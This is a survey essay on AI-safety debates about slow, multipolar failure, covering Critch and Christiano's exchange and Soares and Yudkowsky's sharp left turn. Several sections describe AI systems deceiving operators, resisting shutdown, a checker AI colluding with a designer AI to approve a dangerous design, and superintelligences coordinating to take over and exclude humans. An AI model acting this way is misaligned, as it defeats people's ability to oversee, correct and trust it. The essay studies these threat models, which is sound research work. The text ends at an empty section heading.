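Critch attributed the damage to bargaining. In his account, automated companies reach deals on simple objectives such as output but fail to reach them on complicated ones such as protecting human values. He noted that antitrust law may be part of the reason the boards can't agree to slow down, since such a pact among competitors could look like collusion.

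Christiano regarded a system that keeps its owner satisfied from one decision to the next, while drifting further from what the owner really wants, as a central example of what alignment research exists to prevent rather than a borderline case. He compared it to someone who takes your belongings and returns them only if you check every day. He also said he would expect this failure if researchers made no progress on alignment and companies deployed the machine learning of 2021 as it was.

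Another reader suggested that the two men were imagining different check-ins. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, then a system that needed them would be only slightly misaligned, as Critch said. If each took a large share of the effort of training the system, Christiano's description would be more accurate. The reader guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AI grew more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but thought developers would be unable to keep doing them because competitors would skip them.

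The board's contribution at a check-in also matters. Early on, it might supply information, such as how much legal risk it would accept to win a contract. A machine that lacks this information will sometimes guess wrong, but Christiano's 2018 definition still counts it as aligned, just as it counts an AI that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. So the first part of Critch's example can happen with intent alignment intact. The end of the story can't, at least not for lack of information, because a machine wouldn't need a check-in to learn that its board wants to stay alive. The lost check-ins explain how a company might drift into dealings its board dislikes, but they don't explain extinction unless the machine knows what is coming and carries on, which is misalignment by any definition.

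Several people also asked why the chief executives would not solve the bargaining problem themselves. One reader imagined several of them independently warning their boards of the danger, proposing a joint slowdown, and then taking the proposal to one another. Kosoy argued more generally that if people can build AI that does what its user wants, they can ask it to design AI that cooperates well. Even an AI that was not good at cooperating would have reason to make itself cooperative if it thought its counterparts might do the same. She thought the question needed more research, but found it plausible that cooperation could reduce to "just" solving alignment for one AI and one user.

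Critch and Christiano agreed that an aligned AI is not automatically good at bargaining. An aligned AI that is a mediocre negotiator could lose a great deal for its owner. The delegation argument depends on timing, because AI has to become good at designing agreements before competition has removed the people who would approve them. Another difficulty is Critch's earlier warning that people who leave such designs to AI may be unable to tell whether the results are reasonable. But the AI in his story can run whole industries and bargain faster than any human, so it is hard to see why it would be so much worse at the one negotiation that all the boards want to succeed.

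### Alignment by degrees

Part of the quarrel was about language. Critch complained that Christiano used "aligned" as a yes-or-no property, whereas he meant either a quantity that a system can have more or less of or the process of increasing it. He thought the yes-or-no usage was dangerous because it treats numbers very close to 1 as if they were 1. One to the millionth power is still 1, but

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴

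At that reliability, a million decisions include a hundred bad ones on average.

Like Critch's similar calculation from 2020, this one assumes that errors are independent and that nobody can correct them in time. If the only danger were one flaw shared by every copy of a model, with a 0.01 per cent chance of mattering, the chance of avoiding failure would stay at 99.99 per cent. If people or other machines catch and reverse 99 per cent of the errors, the chance that none goes uncorrected rises to about 37 per cent. If they catch 99.9 per cent, it rises to about 90 per cent. The calculation is therefore more useful as an argument for keeping the ability to correct mistakes, which Critch's boards give up, than as evidence about whether a world full of very reliable AI is doomed.

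Critch considered one possible justification for the yes-or-no usage. A system close enough to perfect alignment might help its makers correct the remaining misalignment, and "aligned" could then mean being within the range where this happens. He doubted that the range was very wide, or that anyone could define it without considering the social setting, such as how hard other people were bargaining.

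Christiano was willing to discuss degrees of alignment, and said that alignment was messier than any single number. But he did not think the machines in the production web were 99.99 per cent aligned. In his view, they know they could do something else that would be far better for their owners, and they don't care. Asking whether machines fail their owners in this way is a more useful test than asking whether the story ends in catastrophe. One reader pointed out that, in a sense, any catastrophe involving AI must involve misalignment somewhere, and if that were all Christiano meant, he could never be wrong. His test allows for disasters that are not alignment failures, since a machine might do its best for its owner and still get everybody killed.

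Another reader tried to construct such a disaster for Critch. In the example, two AI systems each give 90 per cent weight to human values and 10 per cent to controlling resources. Both have learned in training to play Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the only equilibrium is a ruthless contest for resources that makes the Earth uninhabitable, then two mostly aligned systems together produce a result about as misaligned as possible.

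The reader then raised two doubts about the example. First, many alignment researchers imagine an AI that chooses actions by predicting what a well-informed person would approve of. It would join a ruinous contest only if it expected that person to approve, and its bargaining should improve along with its other abilities. Second, systems that bargain badly might also be poor at gathering resources. They might attack each other early and end up crippled, or leave a single winner, which would be tolerable if the winner mostly shared human values. Critch's ending requires systems that bargain well over the simple parts of what they want and badly over the rest. Critch described them that way, but he never said what kind of training would produce such systems.

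### How quickly careful owners would fall behind

Critch also worried that owners who want only more resources would outcompete those who care about other things. An organisation that also wants people to have good relationships with their children has to spend something on that, so it grows more slowly than one that can reinvest everything. Christiano agreed about the direction of the effect and tried to estimate its size. If the world saved 99 per cent of its income on average and he saved only 95 per cent, he said, his share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

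He gave no working, and the simplest calculation gives a smaller loss. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income that its owner saves, then his grows at 95/99 of the world's rate. While the world's wealth multiplies by *G*, his share of it multiplies by

*G*^(95/99 − 1) = *G*^(−4/99)

For *G* = 10,000, this is about 0.69. The world is 10,000 times richer, he is about 6,900 times richer, and his share has fallen by about 31 per cent. His share would halve only after the economy had grown roughly 28-million-fold. So the correction supports his argument that any such selection is far too slow to matter.

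The calculation is much less comforting for someone who keeps saving at today's global rate, which Christiano put at about 25 per cent. In a world that saved 99 per cent, that person would be about ten times richer after the same 10,000-fold growth, but would own about a thousandth of their former share. Christiano's answer is that people would not need to spend so much, because anyone who kept roughly their present standard of living while their income rose a hundredfold would end up saving more than 99 per cent of it. This helps only people who own part of the growing economy, and when the argument resumed in 2025 the main concern was people who have only their wages.

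All of these figures also assume that property is secure, meaning that nobody seizes the slower saver's wealth and whatever invests it hands over the returns on request. Christiano knew this, and said competition would most obviously do harm through insecure property rights, a race to claim resources in space, or war between blocs that saved at different rates. He added that taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than the gap in his example, and that countries with low taxes would pull ahead only very slowly. Property is lost in war on a much larger scale, he said. Critch did not see this as an objection, because harm from competition was his whole point.

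Christiano and Critch disagreed less on this point than they seemed to. Both accepted that keeping humans alive would take very few resources in the long run. Christiano concluded that the forces Critch described were too weak to have any effect before the end of time, unless alignment turned out to require a lot of resources. Critch thought they could be strong in the early years, when several powers were racing and nobody had yet agreed on any rules.

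### A subculture that takes over its host

When asked where this early advantage would come from, Critch described two cultures, A and B, which both have powerful AI and both want to preserve human values. Some people in A form a subculture that cares more about efficient business than about people. The change is too subtle to make the leaders of A and B meet and regulate it. The subculture gradually comes to dominate public discussion in A and makes A more productive, for instance through fully automated companies, until A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders have little power to suppress the subculture, and B lets a similar one grow to keep up. Eventually even the people who favoured these changes lose control of their own existence.

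In this version, the AI is aligned with the people who use it, but those people no longer care whether humanity survives. That answers Kosoy's objection and anticipates the "successionism" that Critch blamed in 2024. But Christiano still asked why the subculture would win. If it won because it was willing to use misaligned AI and B was not, he argued, the cause was misalignment again. If it won by reinvesting everything, the advantage was too small, because B could give everyone alive a rapidly rising standard of living with a fraction of its wealth.

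Christiano also mentioned a possibility raised by Wei Dai, another writer on alignment. Groups whose members all want the same thing may cooperate better than groups with mixed aims, and AI may strengthen this effect. Critch built on this idea, saying that when people in B try to gain influence, the easiest way will often be to copy the subculture or invest in it. That would spread its methods through both societies, and the people using them could coordinate because they share a simple goal. The parts of each society in charge of production would then cooperate so well that they overwhelmed the societies that set them up.

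Christiano tested this with an imaginary widget industry in the United States and another in China. For Critch to be right, the two industries would have to cooperate with each other better than the two countries do, for example by sharing what they know about making widgets. But an American company that gave its knowledge away would do worse than one that sold it, so competition would eliminate companies that gave it away. The United States would also want its industry to sell the knowledge. Companies that survive by maximising their own profits have no particular commitment to production for its own sake, and they face the same bargaining problems as everyone else.

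Critch replied that two monopolies could certainly agree to charge each other less if both gained. He thought the parts of a company that became good at such deals would be the fast and simple ones, and that these would be less aligned with human existence than the company as a whole. He expected them to grow until they controlled the company, with every step looking like a good move for it at the time.

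That reply doesn't really answer the objection, since companies that serve people can make mutually profitable deals too. The remaining argument is about speed. The fast parts of a company win because nobody stops to check them, so checking is costly, and the cost of checking that an AI does what people want is part of the alignment tax. Critch comes close to granting this when he says that coordination costs would by default make human values expensive to preserve. Christiano thought that if alignment was the main expense, the easiest way to reduce it was to work on alignment. Critch said he would try to collect the discussion's confusions in a new post, and the exchange on this point stopped there.

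A sympathetic reviewer of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* also objected that nearly all its scenarios assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes revolt. The reviewer thought more work on the scenarios could probably deal with this.

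### Honest advisers and hair-trigger machines

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about the economics and politics of advanced AI, considered the role of governments in the story. In 2021 the world economy was more than $130 trillion. The United States accounted for more than $20 trillion of that, or more than $40 trillion with its NATO allies and Japan, and China for more than $14 trillion. The AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. Shulman observed that these powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and that they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

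Shulman then supposed that alignment works just well enough that a government's own AI won't blatantly lie to it about an approaching extermination. Very capable AI advisers would warn the leaders of each major power that unregulated AI was going to kill them and everybody else. They would also help each government find and stop any company in its country whose systems threatened it. A handful of governments could force an international slowdown, because they are few enough to bargain and rich enough to give up a lot for safety while staying ahead of smaller rivals. He thought their motive would be closer to the fear of nuclear war than to the weak public spirit that drives climate policy, since the leaders' own lives would be in danger.

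Another reader had drawn the same comparison with nuclear weapons, arguing that a world that kept deploying dangerous AI despite worsening accidents would resemble a Cold War in which both sides used atomic bombs in every conflict where they gave a brief advantage. The long record of nuclear near misses might even show that something pulls people back from the worst outcomes. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because people could compile such a record only if they had survived the near misses.

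Shulman conceded that his argument could fail if AI let tiny companies or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them. He also accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks and wreck the world despite good advice, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He found it very hard to imagine Critch's version, in which competition between company boards kills everyone even though both companies and governments have truthful AI advisers. Critch meant his subculture partly as an answer to this objection, since it grows too quietly to alarm any leader. But a change too subtle for human politicians to notice can still be obvious to an adviser with superhuman abilities, and Critch did not explain how it would escape such an adviser's notice.

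A commenter adapted the "flash war" in Critch's post into a better counterexample, in which no one lies or knowingly gambles with human survival. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems, wrongly believing the systems are very good at making them. The systems want to serve their leaders, but they understand conflict poorly. They recommend automatic commitments to retaliate, explain these honestly, and sincerely expect them to keep the peace. When something triggers the commitments, either events move too fast for people to intervene or the leaders decide that the machines are still their best hope, and both sides fight until nobody can recover.

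Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. An AI powerful enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons should not be terrible at forecasting nuclear war. Bargaining could still break down, but on average the disaster should not surprise the AI's owners, because the AI would have given them realistic odds.

The commenter was less sure. Leaders who had seen AI outperform people at many tasks might assume it would do so at this one too, especially if they were in a hurry, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders turned out to be good judges of their systems, that might be because cooperation researchers had already built the simulations and inspection tools needed to test those systems.

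This scenario passes Christiano's test, since the AI systems have found no better option and hide nothing. It shows that perfect loyalty would not be enough to make AI safe in a crisis, and it gives a definite reason to study how AI systems behave in conflicts with one another. It is weaker support for the slow-failure stories, because the failure happens within hours or days and depends on a particular mistake about competence that testing might reveal. The production web story requires people to lose control over many years while capable AI monitors events throughout.

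### What this side would have researchers do

Critch had argued that companies would pay for alignment anyway, so an additional researcher would do more good elsewhere. Christiano gave several reasons to doubt this. Few people were working on alignment in 2021, so each newcomer made a large proportional difference. If much more money was coming later, early work would be especially valuable, because research fields are hard to expand quickly. AI might also advance so fast that nobody could solve the problem in time without a head start.

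His last reason came from Critch's own story. A board can be satisfied with a misaligned system that performs well and passes every audit people can carry out, so companies would stop paying for alignment well before it was good enough to be safe. In the story, trillion-dollar companies try and fail to make their systems do what they want, which conflicts with the idea that their incentives will solve alignment.

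Christiano also saw a tension between Critch's story and Critch's view that better alignment speeds up deployment. Critch had written that reliability so dominated decisions to deploy technology that he could roughly treat it as the only factor, yet the companies in his story adopt less reliable systems because they are more capable. Critch clarified that he meant a threshold, where companies wait until a system is reliable enough to give them an advantage over competitors. That is a much lower standard than being safe for humanity. This removes the contradiction, but it also suggests that alignment research would be very valuable for raising reliability above the threshold. Christiano and Critch did not settle how better alignment affects deployment dates, partly because so much information about company plans is confidential.

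Christiano agreed that the world would be safer if people could reach good agreements more often, and that some AI research could help. But he saw cooperation as a general aid to solving problems, like sharper thinking or more accurate beliefs, not as the problem itself. He guessed that improving cooperation was a better bet than giving people bigger brains, but a worse one than making their beliefs more accurate. Critch accepted the comparison, with a small reservation about beliefs that make people less willing to cooperate. He summed up his own position as "Failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem", and said that solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano replied that they broadly agreed.

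They still disagreed about the particular research. Christiano expected bargaining among reasonably aligned AI systems to look much like bargaining among humans, so he would rather have people study the failures of existing institutions than work on multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice. Shulman was sceptical of the multi-agent work because he thought aligned systems could do it themselves once they were clever enough, and that bargaining problems between humans while AI was still under development were more urgent. He thought that reasonably good alignment for one AI and one user would remove "a supermajority of the risk", whether the dangerous software came from one company or several. Critch believed that they underrated what technical ideas could do for human cooperation. He pointed to blockchains, the shared ledgers behind digital currencies, which let strangers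 make self-enforcing agreements, though he did not expect them to save the world.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the widely read *Alignment Newsletter*, summarised Critch's post and Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* as versions of one story. Critch had framed it as a failure to coordinate, and Christiano as a failure of intent alignment. Shah thought that solving either problem would make the story implausible, and Critch agreed. Shah's best guess was that, all else equal, one more piece of technical research would do more good on intent alignment than on coordination. But he thought this difference was small for any one person compared with which subject interested them more.

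Critch emphatically welcomed that last point. He said he had been trying to push against a situation in which almost everyone worried about extinction worked on alignment and almost nobody worked on cooperation, and that perhaps he should encourage people to do both. Christiano thought this would meet less resistance. He said that telling promising newcomers not to make alignment cheaper or better is very close to telling them not to work on it, and that such advice mattered most when it reached students. Shah said earlier conversations with Critch had persuaded him that it was not so important to settle which field was better on the margin. A later reviewer accepted that Critch had found real problems that don't depend on any one agent, but thought the biggest dangers came from agents and called the post "a distraction" from them.

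## The charge that slow-failure stories avoid the hardest technical problem

Every slow-failure story has a long middle period in which AI systems do more or less what people trained them to do while the damage builds up. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think this period has little effect on how things end. They expect AI to reach a point where its abilities extend to almost everything and its alignment fails to keep up. They think keeping AI aligned through that change is the hardest part of the technical problem, and that almost nobody is working on it.

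Neither man has written much about the slow-failure stories, and neither seems to have published a full reply to *Gradual Disempowerment*. Most of the charge against those stories is therefore an inference from what the two men say about alignment in general.

### The sharp left turn

Soares illustrated the idea in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) with an imaginary company called OpenMind. The company trains its AI systems in many video games and simulations, and finds that they pursue whatever objective the operators describe in English. It trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for being shut down, and to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, as practice for having little impact on the world. The systems also answer questions about moral dilemmas as well as they answer any others, and the company concludes that alignment was easy.

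In what Soares calls the sharp left turn, one system starts to work well on problems far outside its training. It masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly, probably without specific training for its most skilled feats. Humans similarly reached the Moon without evolution first selecting for good rocket engineers. At the same time, the system's good behaviour turns out to be shallow. It tries to avoid shutdown, and deceives its operators if that helps.

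His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, including hunger and sexual desire. Those ancestors could not have reasoned about genetic fitness, and modern humans have not adopted it as their goal even though they can reason about it. They invented condoms, and they would fight to keep enjoying good food.

Soares explains the difference between abilities and goals with what he calls an attractor well. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so they all pull a system toward the same skills. But a system can use those skills for almost any goal, and nothing as strong pulls its goal toward the one its developers intended. Yudkowsky similarly argues that training can correct a false belief because it leads to wrong predictions, but has no error to correct when a goal looks right in every test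 and is wrong elsewhere.

The new abilities also undermine the old safeguards. A system that reasons well will infer that, whatever its goal, it can't achieve much if someone switches it off. That conclusion conflicts with its trained habit of accepting shutdown, and Soares expects the reasoning to override the habit.

None of this requires an AI to rewrite itself, since humans overtook the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. We also can't infer much about calendar time from the word "sharp." Yudkowsky points out that humans began farming some 40,000 years into a roughly 50,000-year rise, but broke with genetic fitness only later, in a burst of new technology that included contraception. That burst was very fast compared with natural selection, but slow compared with a human life. The evolutionary example therefore can't show whether people would have minutes or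 years to respond to a similar change in AI.

The idea is also hard to test in advance. Soares expects AI to improve on many measures of alignment before the turn, so he doesn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against him. He admits this is inconvenient, because people who doubt him now may keep doubting until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a turn. But he can't specify those thresholds and only hopes to recognise them, so the second test is rather weak.

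### What competition and institutions could do beforehand

If Soares is right, much of what people do during a slow failure would matter less than it seems to. A board could audit its automated chief executive for ten years and find nothing wrong, and a government could tax AI profits and share the money fairly. But both would have dealt only with systems from before the turn, and they might have learned almost nothing about how the same systems would behave afterwards. People could still lose control, even if they were richer and better governed than ever.

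One objection is that no single AI would get so far ahead. Before a small team built a system that could kill everyone, a government or other large organisation would have a slightly worse one and could use it to stop the team's system from taking over. Soares answers that evolution also improved animals continuously, yet humans broke sharply from the trend and now far outperform every other species in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity.

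Critics reply that natural selection was not optimizing very intelligently, or that humans were not so far above the trend. Some say our advantage came from inventing culture, which AI can't invent a second time because it already exists. Soares chose not to argue further, and remarked that disbelieving in the hard problem is a sure way to avoid tackling it. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the critics. His case for ignoring rival systems relies heavily on one example whose explanation is disputed.

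Institutions could still affect whether anyone builds such a system. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe, and MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction without one at over 90 per cent. So the sharp left turn is a reason to doubt that managing AI's gradual spread through society will be enough, but if anything it makes rules on developing more powerful AI more urgent.

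### Soares's test of research plans

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares then asked whether other researchers' plans, if they worked, would help people direct an AI that had been through the turn. He complained that most of the plans either assumed the problem away or tried to go around it. He wrote most of the essay as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of them.

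The plan closest to a multipolar world is Eric Drexler's. As Soares describes it, Drexler says that good engineers don't put everything into one system. They can divide AI into separate services that each help with part of a larger problem and have no goals of their own for the future.

Soares thinks this division will fail because either the services will lack whatever makes general intelligence powerful, and so be too weak to matter, or one of them will contain enough of it to bring back the whole alignment problem, including the hard parts. He also considers Drexler's idea of a special language for these services, expressive enough to make them useful but not dangerous. He replies that somebody else's undivided system would snowball and end the world before people using the limited services could prevent it.

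By contrast, Soares praises John Wentworth's search for "natural abstractions", concepts that very different minds might share because of how the world is. If researchers understood these, they might identify an AI's concepts even after the turn, and then aim the AI at one of them. Soares doubts that the research will succeed, but he says it at least addresses the problem.

The argument against Drexler depends on the claim that engineers can't usefully divide general intelligence. But many narrow services might together run an economy even if none of them could do it alone. Critch's production web starts from much the same possibility, in which specialised companies become dangerous by trading with each other. So if Drexler is right about the engineering, he would avoid Soares's problem but might still face Critch's.

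The essay includes an imaginary Critch who advocates political solutions. He first wants the leading AI teams to agree not to race or cut corners on safety. Soares says the chance for that passed in about late 2015. He adds that even if the teams agreed, their leaders would need to tell good plans from bad ones, and the teams would have to use their cooperation to end the danger before outsiders built something lethal. The imaginary Critch then proposes global regulation, and Soares suggests practising on pandemic preparedness first. Soares says he would welcome both kinds of agreement, but he expects that people will still need a technical solution.

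This is a poor test of Critch's actual programme. By 2022 Critch had spent years asking for technical research on cooperation and accountability, which the imaginary version never mentions. A fairer objection would be that this research helps groups of people and machines make good agreements but doesn't show how to make one very capable machine keep them.

Soares's test would give a similar result for *Gradual Disempowerment*. Most of the paper's proposals concern how much influence people keep, and none is a method for aiming an AI after the turn. But Kulveit and colleagues deliberately leave out the hard problem because they are asking what could go wrong if no sudden loss of control comes first. That omission is a fault only if readers take the paper for a complete account of the risk.

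Soares wrote that "There is dignity in attacking a variety of other real problems", and that solving the sharp left turn would be necessary but not sufficient. He was glad that some people were trying to find a way around it. But he complained that only a few people worked on the central problem, while most newcomers worked on something else and called it alignment. He said he would feel more hopeful if two hundred people were making a hundred fairly independent attempts, even if he expected each attempt to fail.

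### Whether superintelligences would include people in their agreements

Yudkowsky has a separate objection to relying on a multipolar world. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, he imagines twenty superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) with different goals. He argues that they would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. They could examine each other's code to determine which of them would keep a promise, but people couldn't take part because they can't reason reliably about such code.

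For the same reason, he doubts that people could use one superintelligence to check another. Suppose people ask one AI to design molecular machinery and a second to approve the design. The first secretly wants to make as many staples as possible, and the second secretly wants paperclips. The first can commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves a dangerous design. If the second can verify that commitment, it has a reason to approve the design. In a simpler version, the design contains hidden code for a new AI that will divide the universe between them, which a superhuman checker could detect even though the people relying on it could not.

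Yudkowsky and Soares develop the argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say AI systems might inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to trust, or jointly build a third AI to represent them all. Humans offered the same deal could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) suggests that AI systems might also have the advantage of sending each other their internal representations of an idea directly, while people have to put it into words.

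Some legal scholars have proposed giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that they would gain more by trading with people than by fighting them. The supplement replies that the systems could respect each other's property and ignore ours. An AI that took human property need not look untrustworthy to other AIs, just as nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen. The supplement also describes an imaginary city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. It says that the timing of a takeover by the human residents can't be predicted, but that the arrangement confidently can be expected not to last.

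These arguments describe the situation after AI has become vastly more capable than people. Yudkowsky himself says that the deal between the designer and the checker would be beyond human-level intelligences. If AI improves gradually, there could be a long period when systems need human help and can't yet verify one another's promises. During that period, the systems might benefit from compromising with people, who, unlike the mice, would have something to offer.

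Yudkowsky's story also differs from Critch's, in which companies bargain badly over human values. In Yudkowsky's, superintelligences bargain well over everything, and people lose because none of the superintelligences cares about them. Better cooperation among AI systems would help people in Critch's story, but in Yudkowsky's it would hurt them unless some of the systems were aligned.

### What Soares and Yudkowsky say about slow development

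Their clearest statement about a gradual future is a short page in the same supplement, *What if AI is developed only slowly*. They say they are predicting endpoints, not the path. AI might become truly dangerous within six months, or progress might stall for six years and then need another six. In a slow world, they expect more and more power to pass to AI systems. The point of no return comes when some group of them can take the planet's resources for itself. After that, they write, the future goes badly unless the group contains a component that "deeply cares about happy, healthy, free people".

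They accept that people could lose power gradually, and they call the slow case very likely catastrophic. They disagree with the slow-failure writers mainly about what decides the outcome. The page doesn't discuss whether people could become helpless because institutions stop needing them, even if every AI stays loyal to somebody. It also suggests that one caring component might be enough, which is a more hopeful condition than requiring every system to be aligned.

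*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* examines the gradual case in much more detail and reaches a similar conclusion. It assumes a great deal of good luck, including informative experiments on early AI, defences that stop any system that tries to race ahead, and a new economy that protects the Earth as a special zone. Its guess is still that most biological humans would die within 10 to 80 years, and it calls 80 very unrealistic.

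However smooth the takeoff, people would need to solve difficult alignment problems early, because selection would favor digital minds that want to grab as much as possible. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and one such lineage is enough to start the process. Once the solar system has no untapped resources left, these lineages gain at the expense of the others. Superintelligent systems could foresee this and agree to prevent it. But a year's delay could amount to hundreds or thousands of years of experience for them, long enough for new generations to stop caring about anything that people care about.

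Christiano's argument that greedier owners gain ground very slowly assumes that property stays secure, but the essay predicts that it eventually won't. Its author is not very confident in this forecast, and one reader doubted that anyone could plan so far ahead. The reader said that someone who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 might have foreseen trains, but not everything that trains would lead to. If the essay is right, though, a slow failure is a reason to work on the hard technical problem.

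### Christiano's replies

The charge that slow-failure stories leave out deception doesn't fit Christiano's 2019 essay well. The influence-seekers in its "bang" half are deceptive, and they can act together without the elaborate promises Yudkowsky describes, because one failure can set off the next. The charge fits the "whimper" half better. It also fits Christiano's 2021 story in one respect, because he stipulated that inner alignment would be a fairly small problem. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental difficulty and says developers are extremely far from being able to give a superintelligence even a badly chosen goal.

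Influence-seeking still differs from the sharp left turn in what an early inspection could find. Christiano's influence-seekers are already pretending during the years when they seem harmless, so a good enough method of looking inside them might catch them. In Soares's account, a system may have nothing to hide before the turn because it isn't yet capable enough for its good habits to break down. A researcher who looked inside it early could correctly report that no plot existed.

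Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, begins with a long list of agreements. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He also thinks they could arrive soon, without clear warning, and that the world might respond unproductively even if everyone agreed about the danger.

One of Christiano's main disagreements with Yudkowsky is about how much researchers can learn from failure. Yudkowsky argues that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, because a mistake with a sufficiently powerful system would leave nobody to try again. Christiano accepts this, but he thinks researchers can learn much from experiments and failures with weaker systems before then. He also doubts that an AI able to overwhelm humanity with nanotechnology would appear in a world otherwise much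 like today's, because earlier systems would by then have transformed research or killed people in more ordinary ways.

He considers natural selection a weak analogy for training, since developers can deliberately shape what they train. He prefers the comparison with animal breeding. He thinks people carefully bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human ability. The traits might still break down in minds far beyond that range, but by then developers could have had a great deal of help from AI systems that were still friendly.

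The two sides also disagree about where an AI's abilities will come from. Soares expects many of them to come from outside the training process, much as human knowledge is stored in textbooks rather than genes. Training could not then adjust the system's goals as each new ability appeared. If most of the gains come from training instead, developers have many more opportunities to correct the goals.

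Christiano also answered Soares's essay directly. He prefers to find the hardest problem he can describe concretely, show how it defeats a particular approach, and then work on that problem. He said he would agree with Soares if researchers had examined many plausible approaches, seen each of them fail, and introduced the sharp left turn to describe what the failures had in common. He did not yet see it as such a recurring obstacle.

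Rohin Shah agreed that the plans he favoured did little about the sharp left turn, and said this was because he thought it unlikely. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher whose views Soares had imagined in the essay, gave Soares's view perhaps a 20 per cent chance of being right. Even at that probability, the problem would deserve a good deal of work, but there would be plenty of room for research on futures without a sharp left turn.

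## The charge that slow-failure stories describe ordinary governance problems

If slow-failure stories skip the hardest technical problem, what remains may not be specific to AI. Companies lobbied governments, officials chased misleading statistics, and institutions neglected the people they were supposed to serve long before AI existed. The objection is that the stories add AI to these familiar problems and present the result as an existential risk. If so, the remedies would also be familiar, and alignment researchers would have little to add to what auditors, regulators and political scientists already do.

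Christiano partly invited the objection in *What failure looks like* by comparing the early loss of control to lobbying and to principal-agent problems, in which someone hired to act for another person pursues their own interests. He also expected legitimate arguments about whether the purposes of AI systems were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

### Bad measures before and after machine learning

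Tobias Baumann, who studies risks of large-scale future suffering, raised the objection in the comments on *What failure looks like*. He agreed that a sudden takeover was not the most likely failure, but asked why powerful AI should make the problems Christiano described any worse than they already are. People in organisations often pursue whatever is easy to measure, and companies seek influence, but society usually limits the damage to some extent. Baumann called these "perennial issues" that AI might make better or worse, and suggested giving up stories of doom altogether. He thought any inability of machine learning to pursue hard-to-measure goals was a weakness of current methods that a general intelligence should be able to overcome.

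Christiano answered that "machine learning" mostly means a few technologies that try many things and do more of what works, or that consider many options and pick the one they predict will work. Both need some measure of what works, which is why he had written that machine learning would widen the gap between goals people can measure and goals they can't. He agreed that AI did not have to work this way, but he thought this was what was most likely to go wrong. He added that getting past it would, in some real sense, require "solving alignment".

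Baumann's solution is an AI that reliably pursues what people want even when nobody can measure it, and much of alignment research aims to build one. Bad metrics are not a new problem, but Christiano's reply suggests that this version of the problem has a technical part that auditors and regulators could not solve alone.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) points out that the reply still depends on the gap between measurable and unmeasurable goals being much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. Christiano did not make this comparison in any detail. The critique expresses doubt that the gap is large enough to worry about, though it does not call its objections decisive.

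A wider gap between score and real value isn't necessarily harmful, either. Suppose each option's score is its real value plus an independent measurement error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Measured in standard deviations of real value, the best-scoring of ten options scores 2.2 above the mean on average, of which half is real value and half is error. The best of a million scores about 6.9 above the mean, with the same split, so the gap and the benefit have both roughly tripled. More search makes things worse only if some options score well *by* damaging what people care about, as when a police force reduces complaints by frightening the people who complain. Most of Christiano's examples are of this kind, so the main question is how often a powerful search would find such options before anyone stopped it.

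One reader of the 2019 essay thought people would stop this kind of failure fairly often. The reader imagined a system that controls a city's traffic lights and learns to reduce jams by keeping drivers going in circles, because a moving car doesn't count as stuck. If it learned only by trial and error, it would have to cause several public scandals before it discovered which harms it could get away with. The reader concluded that such systems would be neither more powerful nor less aligned than modern capitalism. This argument is less reassuring if a system can predict which tricks people would notice, rather than learning only from its own mistakes.

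Several other commenters gave reasons why AI might improve matters. John Maxwell asked why a system could not search for better measurements as well as better strategies. Rohin Shah somewhat expected people to solve the measurement problem by default, because they could use AI to improve their own reasoning. Carl Shulman thought the halfway state was unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo such things, he expected them to go on to lose nearly all control.

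Jan Kulveit, who later led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*, was also cautiously hopeful in the 2019 comments. He suggested that human values might be a combination of easily measured goals and complicated beliefs about the world, in which case good enough measures could capture them. He did not know whether this would remain true as systems grew more powerful.

These replies support Baumann's view that AI could ease these problems or make them worse. Christiano's argument still holds as a claim about timing, namely that things go badly if trial and error becomes very powerful before people learn to use AI to improve their own judgement.

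### If it has already happened

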